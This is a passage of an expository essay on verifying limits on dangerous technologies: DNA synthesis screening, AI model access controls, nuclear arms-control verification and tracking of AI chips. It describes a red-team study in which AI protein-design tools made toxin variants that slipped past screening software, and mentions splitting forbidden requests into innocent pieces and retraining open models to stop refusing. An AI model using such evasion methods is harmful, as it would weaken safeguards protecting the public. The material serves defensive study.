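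A list of dangerous sequences is also hard to compile. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, government databases of regulated pathogens and toxins aren't organized by sequence. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has therefore maintained a shared database, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to decide with outside experts which sequences every system should catch.

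The customer check matters because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. An order for a sequence that would be acceptable from a public health laboratory can be alarming if the customer has no laboratory.

Attacks seem to be extremely rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large synthesis company, said that "close to zero" people had tried to make malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Almost everyone the software flags is therefore innocent, though a false alarm usually takes a customer only some time and a few emails to resolve. With so few attacks, companies also can't tell from their records how many determined attackers they would catch.

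### Screening without reading the order

Biotechnology companies often want to keep their designs secret, and people who compile lists of hazards have good reason not to publish them. SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography to protect both the designs and the hazard list.

The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece x into a number, H(x). It disguises this number by raising it to a random secret power r, and sends the result, H(x)^r, to SecureDNA's key servers. The servers raise that to the power of their secret key k and send it back, without x being revealed to them. The supplier's software then removes r, leaving H(x)^k. SecureDNA has already run the same calculation on every piece in its hazard list, so a database can search for an identical result. The calculation uses a form of mathematics in which nobody knows a practical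 way to work backwards to r or k. Several servers hold parts of the key, so no operator can use it alone.

This method finds only exact matches, because changing one letter of x produces a completely different number. To catch altered sequences, the developers have to predict which variants of a hazard would still work and add them to the list. *More Than Just A, T, C, and G*, a forum post on screening, says that SecureDNA flags sequences similar to those in its database, which the added variants make possible.

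*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the paper that describes SecureDNA, argues that free automatic screening might remove governments' hesitation to burden their own companies with costs that foreign rivals avoid. It also suggests that states in the Biological Weapons Convention may already be obliged to require free screening, because the treaty requires them to take "any necessary measures" against the development of such weapons. The economic argument is stronger, since states can easily disagree about which measures are necessary.

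The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, offers another screening tool, the Common Mechanism. It searches databases of known hazards and also uses hidden Markov models, each of which is a statistical description of a family of related proteins. Each model records which positions in the protein hardly ever change and which can vary, so it can detect a distant relative that doesn't closely resemble any single database entry. The Common Mechanism also covers customer checks, which are necessary with any screening software because a match doesn't show whether the customer should have what they ordered.

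### What governments require

American screening policy has changed repeatedly. A 2024 federal framework asked for sequences of 200 letters or more to be screened, with the minimum due to fall to 50 in October 2026. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recounts that the Trump administration scrapped the framework in 2025 and promised something more enforceable. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) told lawyers on 2 October that in eleven days the federal standard would switch from judging sequences by what they resemble to judging them by what they do, and that the promised guidance had not appeared.

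*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays the journal Science's account of a national policy that the US government published on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders of 50 letters or more. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, so they should all apply by October 2027.

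The policy replaces a voluntary system with one that somebody has to check, but it doesn't cover anyone who doesn't take federal money, which presumably includes most people planning an attack. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped to develop SecureDNA, hopes companies will respond by screening all their customers, and they may, because one process is often simpler to run than two. He also worries that somebody could order many pieces, each too short for the rule to cover, from different suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards agency responsible for much of the work will get enough money to do it in time.

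Only Congress can extend DNA screening requirements beyond federal grantees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological threats, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the text of a suitable law already exists. ChinaTalk describes a bipartisan Senate bill and a narrower House bill. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping, and ChinaTalk lists the heads of several leading AI companies among the supporters.

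Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require screening across the EU. New Zealand has also been working on rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers. This could extend screening to many large exporters. But a supplier could screen only its American orders carefully, and some suppliers may not need American customers at all. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent, and recommends adding screening to the agenda of talks between the American and Chinese governments.

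Uneven rules also put careful suppliers at a disadvantage. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) points out that screening takes time and money, so less scrupulous competitors can offer lower prices and faster delivery. A legal duty on every supplier to screen would remove that advantage, which helps to explain why parts of the industry want to be regulated.

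*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the suppliers that screen, a plotter who picked a supplier at random would fail about 72 per cent of the time. A plotter who could try three suppliers, with no consequences for being refused, would succeed about 63 per cent of the time. Meeting the goals would therefore not be enough unless suppliers reported the suspicious orders they refused and warned one another.

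Monrad and colleagues want policies that leave outsiders unsure which suppliers might let an order through, because a plotter who knew which ones were careless could choose them deliberately. This is sensible, but it hinders honest customers who want to buy only from careful companies, and it may be hard to combine with a public list of approved suppliers.

### Machines on the laboratory bench

A desktop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so there may be no company to examine the order. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that DNA synthesis should be sold as a service by a few closely monitored providers, and that machines should not be available to just anybody. The market has partly gone the other way, and several companies now sell machines.

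The manufacturer can check who buys a DNA synthesizer, and the November policy requires this for sales to federally funded researchers. But a buyer who passes every check may later resell the machine. A stronger control would have the machine send each sequence for screening before making it, which systems like SecureDNA can support. As with a coded lock on a weapon, an owner with enough time and skill could try to disable the check, and few buyers would accept a laboratory instrument that destroyed itself after a suspected attempt.

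According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the new policy covers only new devices, not those already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the old ones but doesn't require them to. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without synthesizing it. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

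### A test with AI-designed proteins

Screening software recognizes dangerous sequences mainly by their resemblance to known ones. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to ask whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence would no longer resemble known ones but the protein would keep its shape, and perhaps its function. They published the results with colleagues from screening companies, DNA suppliers and IBBIS. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

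AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes a test of screening software. Researchers used three freely available protein-design models to create 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins. They then used another AI program to predict how each variant would fold, and treated those that kept a similar structure as the most likely to work. Four developers of screening software ran the sequences through their tools and then wrote updates to close the gaps the test exposed.

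| Stage | Variants counted | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates, one tool | All | About 23% |
| After the updates, average of the tools | All | 72% |
| After the updates, average of the tools | Those likeliest to work | 97% |

The figures for all variants come from Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the 97 per cent from the team's own preprint. The 23 per cent is a weak performer's result, so the average improvement was smaller than it appears from the first two rows. The 97 per cent is the most relevant figure for safety, because a variant that doesn't work is harmless even if it passes screening. But this figure depends on computer predictions, since the team made none of the proteins.

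A later laboratory study tested the same approach on harmless proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, interpret its results as evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and differ enough to escape the updated software. However, with a 3 per cent miss rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one design through. The attacker would still not know whether that design worked, and each attempt would give a company another chance to notice.

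The 2026 paper also tested whether cutting the redesigned sequences into pieces would hide them. The researchers cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 letters. Two of the four updated tools still worked well on fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had caught when whole. The experiment therefore measured how well cutting hides detectable sequences, not how many dangerous designs escape overall. The researchers also sent all the pieces of a sequence in a single order and counted one flagged piece as a success. A supplier that saw only a few of the pieces would have fewer chances to flag one.

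Wittmann and colleagues expect tools based on resemblance to stop working if AI can design functional proteins that don't resemble any in nature. The alternative is to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry allow only a small fraction of possible proteins to function, and proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case. But in July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues wrote that nobody had such a tool ready for practical use. The American standard that Ram described, with its October deadline, therefore called for companies to have a capability that the field's leading researchers did not think they had yet.

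The team controlled access to its own findings. It warned the screening companies and government experts before publishing, and IBBIS now holds the most sensitive data and releases it only to researchers whose applications it approves. These steps allowed time to repair the software, although anyone could already download the design models.

### Access to AI models

An AI company that runs its models on its own computers can check customers much as a DNA supplier does. It can ask for proof of identity before unlocking certain functions, monitor how people use the model, and train the model or a separate filter to refuse dangerous requests. With tiered access, the company gives trusted customers functions it withholds from the public.

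In 2026, two of the leading developers decided how much help to give partly by who was asking. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards.

Identity matters more here than it does for most DNA orders, because a dangerous request can be identical to a legitimate one. A security engineer looking for a flaw in her own company's software asks the same question as an attacker looking for the same flaw. A filter based only on the content of the request would either block both or allow both. Checking identities makes it possible to allow only the engineer, provided that the attacker can't borrow or steal an approved account.

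Monitoring helps with requests that look harmless one at a time. Somebody might divide a forbidden task into twenty innocent questions, and a filter that checks each one separately would let them all through. A company that keeps records can notice the pattern, at least if the questions all come from one account.

Tiered access also depends on the company approving the right users. If it approves only large, familiar organizations, a small hospital may have no way to test its own systems before attackers get similar tools. But the tiers would barely restrict access if the company approved everyone who asked. DNA suppliers have decades of practice in recognizing genuine laboratories, while AI companies are only starting to learn how to recognize genuine security researchers.

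### When anyone can download a model

The main objection to controlling access to AI is that other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody checks the user's identity or sees the requests, and a skilled user can retrain the model so that it stops refusing. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, any ability a company restricts today will soon be available to everybody.

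Some dangerous abilities can no longer be controlled at the point of access. The protein-design models in the Wittmann study were free to download, so no AI company could have refused an attacker access to them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the US government evaluate such tools, including non-commercial ones, for dangerous abilities as they emerge. This would give some warning, but if the warning came after a tool's release, copies already downloaded couldn't be recalled.

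Supporters of restricted access reply that a delay is still worthwhile. In the earlier example, where protection takes 24 months, delaying the danger by four months while people work on the protection reduces the risk from 21 to 18 per cent. A company can extend their head start by giving them the model before it releases any version to the public.

Whether four months is enough depends on what the defenders have to do. They can find and repair many software flaws in that time, and a good model can help them, but they can't pass a law and probably can't develop and distribute a new vaccine. The Microsoft team took about two years from first suspecting the problem to publishing it, though the updates took only part of that time. Organizations that are slow to install updates would still be exposed when the open model arrived.

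Four months is also an average for general ability, so the lag could be longer for a skill that needs scarce data or a lot of computing power, and shorter for one that developers elsewhere are working on especially hard. It would change if the leading open-weight developers withheld their most dangerous models, or if somebody stole a closed one. Companies and governments that plan around the lag should be prepared to lose it at short notice.

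The objection is much stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones. Someone with a capable open-weight model and a computer can attack other computers directly. Someone who uses the model to design a pathogen still has to turn the design into physical material, and a DNA supplier can refuse the order no matter which model produced the sequence. ChinaTalk makes this point about China, where open models are common, which makes the models themselves harder to control. AI also depends on physical goods that few companies make, above all advanced chips, so governments can apply controls there too.

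Even perfect screening would mainly stop individuals and small groups. After the Microsoft study, Endy warned that too much attention to software flaws could distract from states' secret weapons programmes. A government that makes its own DNA doesn't have to order it from anyone, so its rivals need another way to find out what it is doing.

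## Verifying arms agreements between rival states

Domestic surveillance does not solve the problem of the "safe first strike", because a state could watch all its own citizens and still know nothing about its rival's missiles. Both sides might prefer a treaty limiting the weapons most useful in a surprise attack, but each would worry that the other was secretly keeping some. Verification can make such a treaty possible, even if neither side believes the other is peaceful, as long as each would see the other cheat in time to respond.

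### Detection before breakout

Breakout time is how long a party needs, once it starts to cheat, to obtain the forbidden capability. For a treaty to protect the other side, it must detect the cheating and respond within that time:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose monitors have a 50 per cent chance each month of noticing a violation. They will catch 87.5 per cent of three-month breakouts before the cheater finishes (1 − 0.5³), but only 50 per cent of one-month breakouts. If the other side needs two months to respond, it has to notice a three-month breakout in the first month, so its chance of stopping the cheater in time is also 50 per cent.

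Imperfect monitoring is enough to deter cheating if it makes the expected loss from cheating larger than the expected gain. A government that weighs the two and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught will cheat whenever it would gain more from success than it would lose from the penalty. If the chance of being caught is 87.5 per cent, the gain has to be more than seven times the loss.

False alarms can also destroy a treaty, since a state that wrongly believes its rival has cheated may start to arm. A monitoring system with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month would have a 70 per cent chance of at least one in ten years. Rivals therefore need a way to raise suspicions privately before acting on them. The United States and Russia set up a joint commission for this purpose under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

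Lower limits also increase the gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter against a rival with 1,550 but could be decisive against a rival with none. Verification therefore has to improve as the limits fall.

### Satellites and inspectors

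Governments watch one another with satellites, radars and listening posts, which they call "national technical means". These work without the other side's permission, and they were enough to verify SALT I, the 1972 agreement that first limited American and Soviet long-range missiles. Missile silos are large and don't move, so analysts could count them in satellite pictures. A proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites.

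Mobile missiles are harder to count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many travelled on launchers that could move at night without satellites detecting them, so the treaty needed inspectors. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, but their government later decided it couldn't accept this because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

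It then proposed thorough inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the risk small enough. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence agencies had to find the violation by other means.

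Inspections of long-range weapons lasted much longer. START, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, so counting the missiles gave only an upper limit on the warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the actual warheads. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the limit of 800 was meant to hinder breakout by preventing either side from keeping many spare launchers.

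Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and each missile had its own identifier. An inspector could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host country could cover as long as the inspector could still count them. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. By the tenth anniversary of the treaty's signing, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

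New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on ten of them. If inspectors check ten missiles at random in a year, they have about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If the country overloads 100 missiles, the chance is about 94 per cent. Such inspections are much better at finding large violations than small ones, which is acceptable when a few extra warheads would make little difference in a war.

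### What remains after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but most of its verification had stopped years earlier. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, including data exchanges, and the United States withheld its own data in response. Since the treaty expired, no treaty has limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

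Each side still has its national technical means. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each side could probably use them to count missiles, launchers and heavy bombers with fairly high confidence, but that confidence in the number of deployed warheads would decline over time. A missile looks much the same from above whether it carries one warhead or several. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials nevertheless used these means to conclude that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

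The two countries also have a 1988 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, which didn't expire with New START. On the day the treaty expired, they agreed to restore high-level military talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). These channels may prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't let either country count the other's warheads.

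Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister promised to respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. It would be hard to tell quickly whether either side had stopped respecting them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to U.S. submarines would take many months. Russia could also add hundreds of warheads to its missiles. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double.

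None of this would necessarily make a first strike safe, because both sides could still retaliate from submarines. But a planner who can't count the other side's warheads may assume the worst and add more, giving the other side a reason to do the same.

There have been few signs of a replacement. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Since inspectors are unlikely to return soon, Igor Morić of Princeton and one of the researchers behind *The Aftermath* have proposed that states monitor each other with national or commercial satellites under an agreed arrangement. The proposal covers launchers and bombers, which satellites are good at counting, but counting warheads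 would remain a problem.

### Checking plutonium and listening for explosions

To stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the materials needed to make them. Operators of nuclear plants keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and the agency's inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

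The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also sets timeliness goals, which depend on how much work the material still needs:

| Material | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One month |
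| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | One year |

These goals are meant to ensure that detection comes before breakout, but they don't always do so. The IAEA estimates that a state with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. If the state began just after an inspection, it could finish well within the one-month detection goal. Monitoring gives much more warning when a state has only low-enriched uranium, because the state would first have to enrich the uranium further.

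Small losses are also difficult to notice at large plants. If a factory separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounts alone cannot rule out a loss within that margin, but cameras and seals can help to do so.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but most of its network for detecting nuclear explosions already operates. The network is designed to have 337 facilities around the world. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

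The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The first was weak, probably less than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada found radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. After the 2009 test, the network found no such gas, although the seismic signal was clear.

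This record is impressive, but North Korea wasn't trying to hide these tests. A state could weaken the vibrations by using a much smaller explosion or setting one off in a large underground cavity. American officials have alleged that China has resumed testing, and the Arms Control Association reports that the two governments quietly discussed the allegations in 2026. A network that can reliably detect a one-kiloton explosion may not be able to show whether a very small one took place.

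### Programmes that escaped detection

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors mainly checked the material and buildings Iraq had declared, but much of the secret work took place elsewhere, including in other buildings at a site they visited. The 87.5 per cent in the earlier example is badly misleading here, because extra months of inspections don't improve the chance of finding anything if inspectors never look in the right building.

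Iraq also exploited the time between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash project to make a bomb from enriched uranium in reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking only about twice a year. The Gulf War interrupted the project. With accurate records, inspectors would eventually have found that the fuel was missing, but possibly not before Iraq had a bomb.

Even after the war, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years. They came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. In response to the earlier failure, IAEA members agreed in 1997 on a stronger inspection model that gives inspectors more access to undeclared places and lets them look for tiny traces of nuclear material. Each country has to accept this model separately, so it doesn't apply everywhere.

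The Soviet biological weapons programme was larger and lasted longer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an officially civilian organization.

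In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists disagreed about the cause for years. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik provided much better evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

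Inspections might have deterred some of this work, but compliance would have been difficult to verify, because a fermenter can produce either a vaccine or a weapon and a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive. The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence that an unverified ban can fail, but weaker evidence that inspections would have made this one work.

### Why a state may refuse to be watched

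Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to adequate monitoring because inspectors checking compliance may also see things that would help their government win a war. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives the same balance of power at a lower cost. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why such deals are rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. The monitored state may cheat if monitoring reveals too little, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may attack or use what it has learned to gain a military lead.

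They express the first danger as a condition on how good monitoring must be. Leaving out the model's discounting of future benefits, a deal can deter secret arming only if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, which the rival can use to reward compliance. G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed, compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

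Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival must detect at least 33 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, the rival must detect at least 59 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a faster route to a weapon can make the same inspections inadequate.

Monitoring has an upper limit because it can reveal too much. Suppose that inspections good enough to detect more than 50 per cent of attempts would also show the inspecting state where to bomb, and that it would then rather attack than keep the deal. Any detection rate between 33 and 50 per cent would satisfy both sides for the slower weapon, but no rate would for the faster one. Better inspections would help only if they revealed less about everything else.

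### The evidence for the trade-off

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies and newspapers could follow its progress. But a factory that made civilian aeroplanes could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain resisted them. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies the armed forces had, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

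The best example is Iraq after 1991. The United States wanted proof that Saddam had given up his weapons, but it was also supporting attempts to overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide forbidden work, and inspecting them would have revealed how his guards protected him. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections would threaten the regime. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at places connected with his security.

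American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Because Iraq had deceived them before 1991, the lack of evidence didn't reassure them. The earlier failure of verification made Iraq's true denial harder to believe, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Two cases outside the study also fit the argument. In 2001 the US government rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspections could expose biodefence work and company secrets without reliably catching cheats. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, President Putin said Russia couldn't allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. But governments may use security as an excuse, and Russia also wanted to press the United States to end its support for Ukraine.

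### Objections to Coe and Vaynman

Coe and Vaynman say their cases cover almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that arming. In each case, governments had several reasons to refuse a deal, and it is hard to tell which were decisive.

One alternative explanation is that governments often want an advantage over their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that governments have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. This is true in theory, but a government that expects to win an arms race may see little reason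 to limit it, however good the monitoring is.

They are also too confident that Iraq and the United States would have avoided war without the trade-off. They argue that enough inspectors could have proved Iraq's innocence, as the Iraq Survey Group did after the invasion. But the group worked in an occupied country whose government had already fallen. Saddam would have had little reason to accept anything similar while the United States was trying to remove him, and American leaders might have wanted him gone even if they had known he had no weapons.

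A more serious weakness is the assumption that states punish the cheating they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that American governments tend to avoid confronting violators because they want to protect the agreement and the negotiations around it. A cheater has little to fear from a satellite picture if nobody will act on it. Detection is still useful because it gives the other side the option to respond. But the earlier figure of 87.5 per cent measures detection, and the share of violations that anyone stops may be much lower.

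### What makes a technology verifiable

The record suggests that states can verify limits most easily when the forbidden activity needs something large, rare or noisy. As with individual plots, it also helps if the activity is slow and does not look like ordinary civilian work.

| Activity | What reveals it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Building battleships | Size and years of open construction | Small excesses in weight |
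| Placing missiles in silos | Large, fixed structures | The number of warheads inside |
| Deploying mobile missiles | Factories and inspected bases | Darkness and movement |
| Making plutonium or enriched uranium | Large plants, rare material and chemical traces | Undeclared plants and measurement error |
| Testing nuclear weapons | Vibrations and radioactive gases | Very small explosions or large cavities |
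| Making biological weapons | Sometimes an accident or a defector | Small equipment with many legal uses |

An early step that is slow and conspicuous is usually easier to control than a later step that is quick and easy to disguise. Coe and Vaynman compare making fissile material with turning it into a weapon. Governments can monitor the few large plants that make the material, but designers can test bomb parts at many military bases and claim to be testing ordinary explosives. This explains why the 2015 nuclear deal closely covered Iran's reactors and enrichment plants but allowed much less access to its military bases.

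Opening a civilian plant far from any military secrets to inspectors is also safer than opening a laboratory inside a command centre. A state that already publishes a lot about itself has less to lose from inspections. An independent inspectorate may also help, provided that neither side can control it or steal its information. Iraq had good reason to doubt that this condition was met.

Governments can sometimes make an arms agreement easier to verify by also banning civilian uses of the technology. Between the world wars, they could have made a hidden mechanized army much easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost cars, tractors and lorries. Most useful technologies are too valuable to give up in this way, which is one reason to be cautious about expecting nuclear verification methods to work for biology or AI.

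### Tools and willingness

Verification tools made some agreements possible, but there is little evidence that they made hostile governments want to agree. SALT I is the best case for the tools, because satellites became good enough for verification between 1964 and 1972. But the superpowers also had political reasons to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and the American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* describes it as the first impetus for real nuclear arms control.

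The sensor at the factory gate removed an obstacle in the INF negotiations, but Soviet leaders also had to change their minds about why their generals were resisting inspections, which the sensor alone could not make them do. They concluded that the generals wanted to hide waste and incompetence more than to protect military strength.

New START is the clearest evidence on the other side. Its inspections and data exchanges worked well for years, but Russia and the United States stopped using them when relations collapsed. Better verification tools would help most where both governments already want a limit but fear of cheating holds them back.

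## Verifying limits on AI development

To verify limits on AI development, rival governments would need something they could count. Developers train AI models with data, algorithms and computing power, which researchers call compute. Most proposals for verification start with compute because it comes from chips, which are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The buyers are mostly data-centre operators, because the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling.

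The site needed for a large training run is hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the developer would need about 32,000 chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need about 45 megawatts, enough to supply more than 30,000 American homes.

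Counting chips shows who could carry out such a run, but not what anyone is training. Shavit points out that a model for criminals and a model for doctors may need the same hardware and differ only in code and data. Agreements could instead set a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, explains that inspectors would then have to check all compute above the threshold and that the agreement must specify which types of chip to track. It considers only specialized AI chips and does not settle whether people could break the rules with consumer graphics cards.

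Legal chips also shorten breakout time. A country with a million of them could in theory complete the example run in about three days, although real training doesn't speed up in exact proportion to the number of chips. Monthly inspections would find the evidence only after the model existed, when somebody could already have copied it.

### Counting and locating chips

Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners. Monitors at each factory would count the silicon wafers as they came off the production line, then follow them to the plants that cut and package them. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Each finished chip would have a permanent identification number. The directory would list the owner of each numbered chip and be updated after every sale. Few companies make the machines that print circuits on the wafers, so governments could find new factories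 by tracking those machines.

Such a directory would show who is supposed to have each chip, but not what the owner does with it. It would also miss many older chips. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, and governments may be unable to find some of them. No such international directory exists yet.

Location checks are further along. A trusted server sends a chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. This assumes that the key is still inside the chip.

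Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has built such a tool. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described an early version, which Nvidia had demonstrated privately. It was an optional update that used signal delays to estimate which country a chip was in. The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs open-source software that collects data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chip, Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

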